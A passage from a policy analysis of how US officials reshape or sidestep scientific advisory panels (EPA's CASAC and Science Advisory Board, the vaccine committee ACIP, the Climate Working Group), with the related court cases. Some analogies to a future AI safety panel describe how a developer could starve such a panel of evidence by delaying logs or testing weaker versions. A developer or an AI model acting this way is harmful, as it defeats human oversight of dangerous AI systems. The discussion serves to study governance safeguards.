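The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported that the seven people Regan appointed to CASAC included two of the dismissed members, Boylan and Mark Frampton, a lung specialist. For the Science Advisory Board, EPA said he chose 47 members from 352 candidates after a public call, and an official had told Reilly that career staff would vet the candidates. This was a much more open search than Kennedy's at ACIP. But Regan still had the final say, and he could have formed different kinds of board from the same 352 candidates.

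### Two committees on fine particles

The soot limit is the best example of what a change of members might do, because two successive committees advised on it within about two years. The limit applies to fine particles, or PM2.5, which are no more than 2.5 micrometers across. They come from sources such as burning fuel and wildfires, and researchers have linked them to heart disease and earlier dementia. Since 2012 the EPA had limited the annual average to 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air.

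In December 2019 Cox's committee reported to Wheeler that it could not agree on the annual limit. Some members thought the evidence gave no reason to change it, while others thought recent studies that found health effects below 12 micrograms called it into question. Wheeler kept the limit in December 2020. Reilly sums up the advice as a recommendation to leave the soot standards alone, contrary to the conclusions of the agency's career staff. That summary matches Wheeler's decision but leaves out the disagreement within the committee.

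Regan's committee advised on the question in March 2022, with help from a new specialist panel. All its members agreed that the limit of 12 micrograms was too weak. Most favored a limit between 8 and 10, and the rest favored one between 10 and 11. In 2024 the EPA set the limit at 9. Most members had also wanted a stricter daily limit, but the agency left that unchanged, even though its Administrator had picked the whole committee.

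The two committees gave clearly different advice, but how much of the difference came from their members is less clear. Only the second had a specialist panel, and although the science was similar, the second also had a supplement covering newer studies. Those studies can't be the whole explanation, because the EPA's career staff had already questioned the limit in 2019 without them. The disbanded specialists are a closer comparison, since they met that same year and considered the same evidence as Cox's committee.

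Boylan and Frampton sat on both committees, so their written comments could help too. If those comments moved toward a stricter limit between the two reviews, the new evidence or the specialists' help probably changed some minds. If their views stayed the same, more of the shift must have come from the change in membership.

The disagreement also involved a real question of method. Cox has long argued that a statistical link between soot and deaths does not prove that cutting soot would prevent deaths. Most air pollution epidemiologists think the combined evidence from many kinds of study is strong enough to act on. An Administrator who wants a weaker limit can appoint people who sincerely hold Cox's view and does not need to tell them how to vote.

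Appointing people who seem sympathetic does not always produce favorable advice. According to Reilly, the Trump-era Science Advisory Board surprised observers by criticizing several of the administration's deregulatory proposals. Half its members were still academics when GAO counted, and a board of more than 40 is harder to predict than a committee of seven.

### Who has been appointed since 2025

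On January 28, 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed both boards again. Acting Administrator James Payne sent the dismissal email a day before the Senate confirmed Lee Zeldin to run the agency. A press officer said the aim was to "reverse the politicization" of the boards under Biden, according to Michigan Public's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* (2025). This complaint was vaguer than Regan's, which an auditor had partly confirmed. The dismissals interrupted CASAC's early work on the ozone standard.

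Zeldin opened nominations in May 2025 and named a new CASAC on March 9, 2026, more than 13 months after the dismissals. Cox returned as chairman. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026) lists no university employer for any of the seven members. Two work for state environmental agencies, in Texas and Indiana, one for the steelmaker Nucor, and one for the carbon black manufacturer Orion Engineered Carbons. Cox and the statistician Stanley Young have their own consultancies.

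The seventh member, Brian Joondeph, is an ophthalmologist and political commentator who fills the seat reserved for a physician. Joselow (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that for 50 years the seat had gone to lung specialists, cardiologists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution. Joondeph's appointment satisfies the wording of the Clean Air Act, which requires a physician without specifying a specialty. A law that reserved a seat on an AI panel for "a computer scientist" would likewise allow the appointment of one without relevant expertise.

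The new committee has defenders. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* calls Cox and Young "eminent figures" who will improve the agency's policy, and says Young's removal from the Science Advisory Board in 2021 had little precedent. The association discloses ties to both men. Zeldin stressed that he had given state regulators two seats where the law requires one.

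The new Science Advisory Board is more academic than the smaller committee, to which Zeldin appointed no university scientists. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists 37 people, of whom 21 (57%) have a university affiliation, compared with 50% in March 2018 and 77% in January 2017. Five work for Chemours, Corteva, Dow or ExxonMobil. The board gives general advice, while the smaller committee's advice carries weight in court. One would expect these appointments from an official who cared most about the findings with legal consequences, but two sets of appointments are weak evidence of a motive, and affiliations don't reveal how anyone will vote.

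CASAC held its first public meeting on July 22, 2026, almost 18 months after the dismissals. In comments for that meeting, the Environmental Protection Network and former CASAC members asked the EPA to bring back specialist panels for its reviews of lead, ozone and nitrogen dioxide.

Fixed terms protect a panel only if someone fills the seats when they end. Another EPA committee, which advises on children's health, emptied without any dismissals after its members' terms ended in February 2026 and the agency missed its own March deadline for naming successors. By the end of September the committee had not met for over a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026). The administration had given the committee a part in its own strategy on children's health, as Borst (2026) noted in *EPA's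 children's health advisory committee languishes*, so hostility is not the obvious explanation.

### Whether each reset made the next one easier

The officials' words suggest that they borrowed from one another. In 2021 Regan's press office wrote that his decision to "reset" the boards emphasized their importance "to EPA's mission of protecting human health and the environment". Payne's email of January 2025, quoted in The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*, also used the word "reset" and repeated the phrase about EPA's mission exactly. The dismissals in both years had a similar justification, that the previous administration had corrupted the boards.

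Regan's method was harsher than Pruitt's. Pruitt relied mostly on eligibility rules and expiring terms, and 26 of the 47 members of the Science Advisory Board were still there 15 months after Trump first took office. Regan removed every member. Foley Hoag's account, in which Regan "simply undid the wholesale replacements" of the first Trump administration, understates this difference. Regan's reasons were better documented, but he also showed that an Administrator could dismiss both boards in a morning and have new ones within months. This lowers C in the earlier formula because it makes panels easier to replace, and a successor who does the same can answer critics by citing Regan.

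This doesn't prove that the 2025 dismissals depended on those of 2021. Barbara Turpin, one of the CASAC members dismissed in 2025, said she was not surprised "because this happened last time Trump was president", which traces the precedent to Pruitt and Wheeler. Kennedy also dismissed every member of ACIP a few months later, although that committee had no comparable precedent, so the administration might have cleared the EPA's boards whatever Regan had done.

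The most direct evidence would be internal memos from late 2024 and January 2025 in which officials cited Regan's decision as a reason to expect little trouble. Researchers could also compare committees across the government. If earlier resets matter, a new administration should dismiss committees that have been reset before more often than similar committees that haven't. The comparison would have to account for how controversial each committee is, since controversial committees attract resets in the first place. Researchers could also check whether the Republicans who protested in 2021 stayed silent in 2025 while Regan's defenders protested. If so, objections to a reset would do an official little harm, because they would come only from the other party.

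A lawyer at Foley Hoag suggests that repeated resets may eventually lead judges to doubt the boards' objectivity and give their advice less weight. An Administrator would then gain less by packing CASAC, but a future committee chosen with care would also have less influence in court.

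## Ways to defeat a panel without replacing its members

An official who dislikes a panel's likely finding can get around the panel without replacing its members, by deciding without consulting it, controlling the evidence it receives, setting up a rival body, or leaving it with too few members to vote. Kennedy and his department used several of these methods on the vaccine panel ACIP, in addition to dismissing its members.

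### Deciding without the panel

Bypass means making a decision without consulting the panel whose advice law or custom requires. The official finds a general power that seems to cover the decision and collects advice from people who already agree. The official then issues the decision in the same form as the panel's findings, so doctors, insurers and states follow it as before.

The CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 in roughly this way in January 2026. On December 5, 2025, President Trump told the health department to "fast track" a comparison of the US schedule with those of other countries. Thirty-one days later Jim O'Neill, then acting CDC director, issued a new schedule based on recommendations from the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. None of the three then worked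 for the CDC or sat on ACIP, as Murphy pointed out. O'Neill moved the flu and rotavirus vaccines to shared decision-making. The hepatitis A, hepatitis B and meningococcal vaccines remained recommended by default only for high-risk groups.

Comparing the schedule with those of other rich countries is sensible, and O'Neill said he had talked to health officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark, but ACIP could have considered the same comparison. By January its members were Kennedy's own appointees, so it is less likely that the department bypassed the committee because it was hostile. Perhaps the department wanted to move quickly, or perhaps nobody there thought the law required a vote.

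The department's lawyers defended the change by citing the health secretary's general power to assist and advise the states. They read that power so broadly that when Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, they said no. Murphy answered that a specific statute overrides a general one, and that Congress would have had no reason to name ACIP in four benefit programs if the CDC's director could ignore the committee. He concluded that O'Neill probably lacked the authority to issue the schedule, and the government has not appealed that part of the ruling.

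The ruling came 70 days after the new schedule. But Murphy granted no preliminary relief against an earlier bypass, Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines. Georgetown CCF, a children's health policy center, summarizes his reasoning in *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*. If the order was a final decision, later decisions might already have superseded it, and if it was not final, he could not review it. He did not decide whether it was final. Courts may therefore find it difficult to stop an official who issues an informal order and then replaces it every few months.

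After losing in March, the administration tried the regular process before trying to bypass it again. The White House's *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations with Best Practices* (2026), Trump's executive order of May 29, directed the CDC and ACIP to review the comparison with other countries and update the schedule if the law allowed. It also directed agencies to follow whatever schedule ACIP recommended and the CDC adopted. Nothing came of the order because ACIP could not meet.

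On August 10, Trump "declared" a set of recommendations himself in the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). They include the same 11 vaccines for all children and the same lower categories as O'Neill's suspended schedule. Trump added that doctors should replace the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with three separate shots once manufacturers offer them in the US. The order mentions ACIP only once, where Trump blames litigation over the committee's composition for delaying his policy.

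The August order avoids Murphy's objection, but Trump went around the panel so openly that his message lost most of its legal force. The order is not written as an amendment to the CDC schedule, and insurers' duties still depend on what ACIP recommends and the CDC adopts. Trump told agencies to advance his list as far as the law allows and advised states to consider changing their school requirements, which only states can set. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicts no immediate or sweeping effect, partly because more states now set policy without following federal recommendations. Bill Cassidy, the Republican doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, wrote that the president "does not have the expertise to make these changes", according to AP's *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026).

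Anyone can detect a bypass by checking whether the panel voted for each change. The assessment behind O'Neill's schedule cited ACIP's votes on COVID-19 and hepatitis B, which might have satisfied a casual reader, but no ACIP vote supported the other changes.

### Controlling what the panel sees and when it meets

Outside experts who meet a few times a year depend on other people to choose the questions, collect the studies and draft the options. An official who wants a different answer can replace those people, drop reviewers who would object, and keep unwelcome questions off the agenda. The members still vote freely, but only on the questions and options they are given.

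Withholding evidence can change the vote of an honest panel. Suppose the members of an AI panel think there is a 30% chance that a system can help an amateur build a weapon, and would certify an emergency above 50%. The developer holds a test log that is six times as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it is not. Seeing the log would raise the members' odds from 3:7 to 18:7, or 72%, and they would certify. Without it they stay at 30% and vote no. If they knew that somebody was withholding a log, they might reasonably become more suspicious, so the method works best when they don't know what evidence exists.

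At ACIP, work groups do much of this preparation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* describes guidance from 2018 under which each group has only two voting members and a CDC expert, besides anyone from the liaison organizations. So the liaisons were potentially a large share of the people who had read the studies closely.

When Kennedy's department barred the liaisons from the work groups, they kept their non-voting seats at full meetings. They could still object in public, but only after someone else had summarized the evidence and written the draft. The department's complaint about special interests had some basis, because the liaison organizations included the trade associations of the drug and biotechnology industries. They also included associations of nurses, pediatricians, and state and local health officials. Excluding the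 two industry associations, or requiring all the organizations to disclose their funding, would have addressed the complaint with much less loss of expertise.

Kevin Ault, an obstetrician and former ACIP member, told CIDRAP that the new committee's hepatitis B discussion focused on one study suggesting the birth dose was unsafe instead of on the dozens of studies available. Ault is a critic of the new committee, and testing his claim would require the full meeting papers. If he is right, the choice of study may have mattered as much as the choice of members. An experienced work group would normally challenge that kind of selection before a vote.

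CDC's *Amendment to the Charter of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, the charter in force before April 2026, already gave the government control of the committee's agenda. A CDC employee, the designated federal officer, prepared every agenda, called every meeting and could adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The charter limited this power slightly. It set a norm of about three meetings a year and required the committee to consider each newly licensed vaccine, as appropriate, at its next regular meeting.

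Georgetown CCF's *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026) compared the texts and found that the 2026 revision loosened several such limits. The 2026 staffing figure comes from the Federal Register notice re-establishing the committee (2026) and may be based on a different way of counting staff.

| Subject | Earlier charter | 2026 charter or notice |
|---|---|---|
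| Meetings | About three a year | When the federal officer decides, after consulting the chair |
| Publishing adopted recommendations | The CDC publishes them in its weekly report | The CDC may publish them there |
| Staff support | 9.4 person-years | Three federal personnel |
| Liaison organizations | 30 | 33, with four added and the obstetricians' college gone |

The obstetricians' college had left voluntarily in February. Goodman (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.’s HHS rewrites rules governing key CDC vaccine committee* that three of the new liaisons are groups that think officials hide or underreport vaccine risks. It is odd to exclude medical societies from the work groups as special interests and then give formal seats to organizations with strong positions of their own, although liaisons don't vote and adding critics can improve a committee's debates. Georgetown CCF adds that Aaron Siri,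 a lawyer for a group critical of vaccines, had sent Kennedy proposals for the charter, and that some seem to have made it into the text.

Kennedy also changed the questions the committee considers. The charter now directs members to look for gaps in safety research and to examine the cumulative effects of the whole childhood schedule, ingredients such as aluminum, and other countries' schedules. Demetre Daskalakis, who resigned from a senior CDC post over vaccine policy, told Goodman that the charter seemed to focus the committee on risk alone. The committee still has to review vaccines' benefits, so that is a slight overstatement. But a committee that spends most of a two-day meeting on possible harms will have less time to discuss the diseases the vaccines prevent.

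*Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (AP, 2026) reports the department's position that renewing the charter was a routine legal requirement and signaled no wider change of policy. A later statement to CIDRAP said that the revision clarified the committee's role and improved its transparency and efficiency. Renewal every two years is routine, but it did not require dropping the meeting norm and the publication rule, and neither change makes the committee more transparent.

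Four infectious disease and pharmacy societies objected in PIDS's *New ACIP Charter Will Delay Vaccine Access* (2026) that the charter moves governance of the committee from immunization experts to the CDC's director. This overstates the change, because the committee already reported to the director and a CDC employee ran its meetings. Their complaint about the lack of a meeting schedule is stronger. Drug Topics' *New ACIP Charter May Potentially Delay Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) notes that in many states a pharmacist's authority to give a vaccine depends directly on the federal vaccine schedule, so the committee's failure to meet can stop pharmacists from giving a vaccine. AACP (2026), the association of US pharmacy colleges, published a request from pharmacy groups for a minimum number of meetings, compulsory publication and clear records.

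Controlling a panel's inputs is harder to detect than bypassing the panel. Outsiders can compare successive charters, staffing levels and work group rosters, and check whether the studies shown to members match the published literature. When the evidence is secret, the best sign would be a list of what members requested and what they did not get.

### Setting up a rival

An official can set up a rival panel to cite experts other than those on the existing one. The official picks a small group, gives it a question that the existing panel already handles, and publishes its report in time to support a decision. Most readers of the decision will see only that a scientific panel reached a finding.

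In 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, picked five researchers for what became the Climate Working Group. All five had publicly questioned mainstream conclusions about how serious climate change is. In April the administration had dismissed the scientists who were preparing the next national climate assessment, a regular government review. Wright's group worked in private for a few months, and his department released its report on July 29. The same day, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, citing the report as support. The finding was a legal trigger that obliged the EPA to regulate vehicle emissions.

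Wright wrote in the report's foreword that he had exerted no control over the authors' conclusions. This may well be true, but he had little need to control them, because their views were on the record when he chose them. His better defense is that government reviews of climate science can discourage dissent and that a critical report is a useful test. The report would have been a more useful test if people who disagreed had sat on the group or reviewed its drafts in public.

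The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025, arguing that the department had ignored FACA's rules on open meetings and balanced membership. Wright dissolved the group in September, and the government argued that this ended the case. Judge William Young disagreed and ruled in January 2026 that the department had violated the act. By then the report had been public for six months. The EPA completed the repeal in February, basing it mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act instead of the group's science. It is hard to say how much Wright gained from the group. It helped launch the proposal, but the legal trouble around it may have made the EPA more reluctant to rely on it in the final repeal.

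In his August order on vaccines, Trump began to set up another rival to ACIP. He told the government to reassess his recommendations based on the findings of the health department's Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines. He also gave the task force 90 days to plan, among other things, how to adjust the timing of the childhood schedule, a subject on which ACIP normally advises. By law the task force consists of the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the FDA and the CDC, and FACA does not cover committees made up entirely of federal officials. The task force therefore avoids the balance requirement that led to the suspension of ACIP's new members. But it lacks ACIP's powers, because the statutes on insurance and free vaccines name only ACIP.

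An outsider should suspect that a new group is a rival to an established body on the same subject when the official who chose the group's members publishes its report alongside a decision that depends on it, and the established body was never asked. The timing alone proves little, since governments often commission a report because they have a decision to make.

### Leaving the panel unable to act

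An official can prevent an unwelcome finding by keeping a panel from meeting or voting. The official can dismiss members without naming successors, leave vacancies open until the panel loses its quorum (the minimum number of members it needs to act), or never fill the seats. Unlike restaffing, these methods do not require finding people willing to serve.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest thing the US government had to an accident investigator for computer security. President Biden ordered its creation within the Department of Homeland Security in 2021. In 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft, whose avoidable security failures had let Chinese hackers read officials' email. It was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had breached several American telephone companies, when Trump took office on January 20, 2025. That day the department's acting secretary,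 Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. He said he wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first.

Huffman's order covered every committee in the department, so it is weak evidence that anybody wanted to stop this investigation in particular. But it stopped the investigation whatever the motive. No statute protected the board, and the board could not compel companies to hand over evidence, so no one outside the government could insist that it finish its work.

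The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a firmer legal basis. Congress made it an independent agency with five seats to check whether counterterrorism programs protect privacy, and it needs three members for a quorum. One seat was already empty in January 2025 when Trump dismissed the three members chosen by Democrats, which left one Republican. The board could no longer open new investigations or issue official reports. It had also lacked a quorum for much of 2017 and 2018, when members left and nobody replaced them. An administration could disable the board in a day by dismissing members, or more quietly by leaving seats empty as terms end or members resign.

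The Independent Payment Advisory Board never had any members. Congress created it in 2010 to propose savings in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending would grow faster than a set target, the board's proposals would take effect unless Congress passed something else. Opponents attacked it as a rationing panel, President Obama nominated nobody for its 15 seats, and Congress abolished it in 2018. Spending growth had stayed below the target, so the vacancies blocked no savings. If growth had exceeded the target, the health secretary would have had to write the proposals instead, so an administration could have gained power by leaving the seats empty.

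A panel also ceases to exist if its charter lapses. ACIP's lapsed in April 2026 because the CDC missed a notice deadline that the General Services Administration had introduced four months earlier. The CDC soon corrected the mistake, but whenever a charter comes up for renewal, an unfriendly official could end the panel by not renewing it. A rule against dismissing members would not have helped ACIP, since the committee itself no longer existed. Another federal vaccine committee, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (August 2026).

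A provision that lets a panel keep working when members can't vote can also move power away from those members. Under ACIP's earlier charter, if absences or conflicts of interest left too few members eligible to vote, the federal officer could temporarily give votes to officials from six government health bodies. The aim was presumably to stop one conflicted member from blocking a vote. But someone who wanted a certain result could read the conflict rules strictly, disqualify several members and let government employees decide.

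Loss of quorum is the easiest of these methods to detect. An outsider needs to know only the number of sitting members, the quorum, the date of the last meeting and any pending nominations. It is much harder to tell whether the loss was deliberate, since slow vetting and neglect also leave seats empty.

### What happens when the law protects only the seats

An official who can choose among these methods will weigh each one's benefits against its drawbacks. Suppose the official values the preferred finding at 100 and measures drawbacks on the same scale. Restaffing would raise the chance of getting that finding by 50 percentage points, with drawbacks of 10, for a net gain of 40. Withholding evidence would raise the chance by only 30 points, with drawbacks of 5, for a net gain of 25, so the official restaffs. If a new law forbids dismissal without cause and raises the drawbacks of restaffing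 to 45, the net gain from restaffing falls to 5, and the official withholds evidence instead.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever a reform makes one method harder and leaves the others alone. Protecting the seats helped by reducing the official's gain from 40 to 25, but it could not reduce the gain below what the next easiest method offers. The switch to another method also makes the interference harder to notice, because a mass dismissal makes the news and giving the panel less evidence usually does not.

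An official's choice of method depends on the finding they want. Emptying a panel doesn't help someone who needs a declaration, but creating a rival panel or bypassing the existing one can help either to obtain a declaration or to prevent one. Selective evidence can also serve both aims. For example, an agency that wants an emergency declared can share its most alarming reports and withhold the reassuring ones.

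Control of inputs would probably matter most for a panel that gets its evidence from AI companies or intelligence agencies. ACIP's excluded reviewers could still read the published studies, and the pediatricians' academy and the obstetricians' college have each issued their own vaccine schedules. Outside experts could not do the same for an AI system whose test results are on a developer's servers. The developer could also deprive the panel of reliable evidence without any official's help, by sending logs late, testing a weaker version of the system or calling the worst results trade secrets. An intelligence agency could classify a report above the members' clearances, or take months to clear a member who asks awkward questions.

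Unlike the other methods, having members vote on incomplete evidence gives the official a finding with their signatures on it, and secrecy rules may stop them from explaining what they had not seen. If an official bypasses the panel or cites a rival, its members can say in public that they disagree, and if the panel has no quorum, there is no finding to cite.

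## Legal limits on dismissing and choosing members

US courts have done little to stop officials from dismissing advisers. Most advisers serve at will, so a dismissed member has few grounds to sue. Challengers have had more success contesting the replacements or the rule behind them, because federal law sets loose standards for choosing members.

The most developed example is *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*. In March 2026, Judge Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members of the vaccine committee ACIP, but he did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members.

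### How Murphy reached his decision

FACA does not itself give private groups a right to sue over an unbalanced committee. The medical societies therefore relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or that the agency has not reasonably explained.

The societies first had to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Murphy reasoned that Congress wrote the fair balance requirement partly to give people directly affected by a committee's work some representation on it. He concluded that an agency injures those people if it ignores the requirement, because it denies them something Congress meant them to have. The societies qualified because ACIP's recommendations shape their members' daily work. Their former places in ACIP's work groups helped prove that interest.

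Murphy then had to decide what a fair balance would be. The federal appeals court in Boston, the First Circuit, had held in 2020 that judges should ask whether a committee's balance is fair for the functions its agency has assigned to it. ACIP's function is to advise on the use of vaccines, so he took his standard from the list of vaccine expertise in its charter, a document that FACA requires.

At most six of the 15 members met that standard. Murphy found no vaccine experience in the evidence for six others, and he thought the remaining three had some experience that fell short of expertise. Retsef Levi had published two papers on vaccines, both within a few months of his appointment. Robert Malone had worked on early mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s, which Murphy considered too long ago.

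The count of six partly reflects the government's weak defense. Its lawyers gave Murphy little beyond the short biographies on ACIP's website, and he accepted that fuller evidence might show more expertise. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who opposes the ruling, says in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the Justice Department could have filed the members' résumés and sworn statements about their experience, but "did none of that".

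The most debatable part of Murphy's reasoning is the step from expertise to balance. FACA refers to points of view and to the functions a committee performs, but doesn't mention expertise. Murphy answered that the views to be balanced are those within the relevant expert community, which people outside it can't represent. That argument is strong against a committee of non-specialists. It would be much weaker against an official who filled an AI panel with accomplished researchers who all doubted that current systems were dangerous, or who were all convinced that they were. The societies had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines, but Murphy based his ruling on the members' qualifications. He did not rule on the claim that Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee.

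Federal regulations tell agencies to conduct "broad outreach" for candidates, and ACIP had a membership balance plan that described how to do it. Kennedy followed neither in the hurried search for members. Murphy treated this as further evidence that the committee was unbalanced, and also as a separate legal fault, because an agency has to explain why it is abandoning an established practice.

A future challenger may not have such a plan to cite, because the December 2025 rewrite of the federal rules removed the requirement to write one. The change came after Kennedy had made most of his appointments. ACIP still had its plan from January 2024, but a committee created today might have none. The less an agency writes down about how it will choose members, the harder it is for a judge to find that it broke its own commitments.

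To suspend government action before a trial, a court must also find that waiting would cause harm it could not repair later. Murphy admitted that this was "a close call". He relied on the unpaid time and expense that further changes would impose on doctors and their societies, who could not recover the money from the government. He also relied on signs that the committee would vote again at its March meeting.

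The societies wanted Murphy to bar the committee from meeting. The government said that if he found an imbalance, he should suspend only enough members to correct it. Murphy thought a ban on meetings was too intrusive, and the government's remedy would have had him choosing a committee by vetoing people one at a time. Because he believed a faulty process had tainted the whole group, he suspended all 13 challenged appointments, including those of four people whose qualifications he had not faulted. Kennedy could still appoint others.

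### The government's appeal

In April 2026 the government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, so the committee's 2025 votes and the CDC's January schedule will stay suspended whatever the appeals court decides. If the 13 members returned, they would have to hold those votes again for the results to count.

In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argue for the government that nobody is injured by who sits on an advisory committee. If doctors lose money, it is because the CDC's director adopted a recommendation and insurers and patients then made their own choices. The government also argues that an appointment is not a "final agency action", the only kind a court may review under the Administrative Procedure Act, because it has no legal consequences by itself and because Kennedy made his appointments in several batches over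 seven months instead of announcing one policy. On this view, Murphy should have acted against the adopted recommendations and left the members in place.

The lawyers also warn that the ruling is a "template for judicial credentialing" of advisers across the government. This worry is reasonable because Murphy reviewed the members one by one without saying how much deference he owed the Secretary on each. A judge who disliked an administration could do the same to a committee with much better members. The lawyers asked the appeals court to at least say what standard applies.

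The societies must argue that ACIP's votes matter enough to injure them, but not so much that ACIP stops being an advisory committee under FACA. The government must argue that the votes have no consequences of their own, yet it opens its motion by complaining that Murphy has "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system", and says that no new vaccine can join the schedule without a working committee.

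Three appeal judges heard the case on October 6, 2026, and were skeptical of the remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained in his order why the law authorized him to block the appointees, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). "It's hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address," he said. Muyskens (2026), in *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, also reported that one judge could not tell what authority the order was based on.

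*The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, gives the fullest account of the hearing. Robert Malone has a stake in the outcome as one of the 13 suspended members, but the account quotes the exchanges at length. Barron's main difficulty was with Murphy's use of section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a court to "postpone the effective date" of an agency's action. The members had already taken their seats, so Barron saw nothing left to postpone. Andrew Pincus, the societies' lawyer, conceded that section 705 was "a little hard" to apply here and suggested that the power might come from elsewhere.

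Pincus may have conceded too much. The same sentence in section 705 also lets a court "preserve status or rights" until a case ends, and judges have often used it to suspend policies already in force. It is less clear whether a person's seat on a committee is such a status or right.

Judge William Kayatta asked whether the pediatricians would still be injured if the 13 members met and adopted exactly the recommendation the pediatricians wanted. Pincus said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. That answer is consistent with Murphy's reasoning, but it makes the injury look abstract. The third judge, Joshua Dunlap, asked which final action Murphy had reviewed. Pincus said it could be either a new policy of reshaping the committee or the committee's composition itself.

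The judges had not ruled by mid-November, and their grounds will matter more than who wins. If they decide only that Murphy chose the wrong remedy, a future judge could still suspend an unbalanced panel's votes. If they decide that nobody has standing to challenge appointments, or that appointments are never final action, officials in that circuit could fill a panel more or less as they liked, and challengers would have to wait for a decision based on the panel's advice before they could sue.

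The government never asked the courts to put Murphy's order on hold during the appeal. Siri cites this and the failure to appoint a new committee as signs that the Justice Department wasn't really trying to win. In June, the societies opposed the request for a faster appeal and told the court that the health department had stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. Outside observers would have difficulty telling whether the government acted out of caution, poor organization or deliberate choice.

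### The lawsuits over the EPA's boards

The First Circuit decision that Murphy relied on, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, concerned the EPA's 2017 ban on advisers who held its research grants. In March 2020 the appeals court revived the Union's lawsuit, which a lower court had dismissed, and held that judges could enforce the fair balance requirement. The 2008 ruling on trade committees, which went the other way, came from the Ninth Circuit, so whether a challenge can proceed can depend on where the challenger sues.

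Two other courts ruled against the grant ban that year on simpler grounds. In February a federal judge in New York found that the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its practice of letting grant holders serve, and in April the appeals court in Washington also faulted the agency's explanation. Neither court had to decide what a balanced board would look like, which makes this kind of challenge easier to win. But an agency that loses this way can adopt the same rule again if it gives better reasons.

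The government's lawyers think the EPA cases help them. Woodward and Zorn argue that the EPA had issued a single written directive excluding a whole class of scientists, which gave a court something definite to review, and that the remedy applied to the directive and not to anybody's appointment. Kennedy issued no directive. This reading of the precedent is plausible, but it would reward bad practice, because an official who announced and defended an eligibility rule would face review, while one who made the same choices without writing down a reason would escape it. The remedy in the EPA cases was also weak because it left the people appointed under the ban in their seats, which is the same reason the lawyers find it attractive.

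Some of the EPA advisers whom Michael Regan dismissed in 2021 sued, claiming that his new boards were not fairly balanced. A federal district court rejected their claims, according to Malone and Malone in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*. Malone and Malone ask why a judge stopped ACIP's reconstitution when courts had let earlier ones go ahead, and they are puzzled that the government made so little use of this history.

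Part of the answer may be how each official chose the new members. Regan held an open search and chose people whose backgrounds fitted the boards' work. Murphy's ruling rested mainly on the new members' lack of expertise and a closed search, problems that were largely absent from Regan's process. Neither case stopped an official from dismissing an entire committee. Together, the cases suggest that a mass dismissal can survive in court if the official advertises the vacancies and appoints people with the right credentials, even if they lean the way the official wants.

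### Why binding findings lose protection

Officials can often ignore advice, so legislators who want an AI panel to have influence will be tempted to make its findings binding. But a panel with that power could count as operational rather than advisory, and so be exempt from FACA's requirements of balance and openness. Its members would also probably become "officers of the United States", a constitutional category for people who hold a continuing post and exercise significant authority under federal law.

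The President must nominate principal officers and the Senate must confirm them. For inferior officers, who work under someone else's supervision, Congress can give the appointment power to the President alone, a court or the head of a department. These rules govern who may make an appointment, but they don't require a panel's membership to be balanced or even expert.

The Supreme Court applied the Constitution's rules on appointing officers to a health panel in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* in June 2025. The US Preventive Services Task Force rates services such as cancer screening, and insurers must cover the ones it rates highly. A Texas company that objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs argued that the members had so much power that the Senate should have confirmed them. The Court held, six to three, that the members were inferior officers whom the health secretary could appoint,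 mainly because the secretary could dismiss them at will and could review and block their recommendations before they took effect. A statute required the members to be independent and, as far as practicable, shielded from political pressure, but the Court did not think this prevented the secretary from dismissing them.

The task force kept its legal authority because a politician could control it. If Congress had clearly protected the members from dismissal and their decisions from review, the members would have looked more like principal officers, and their appointments might have been invalid.

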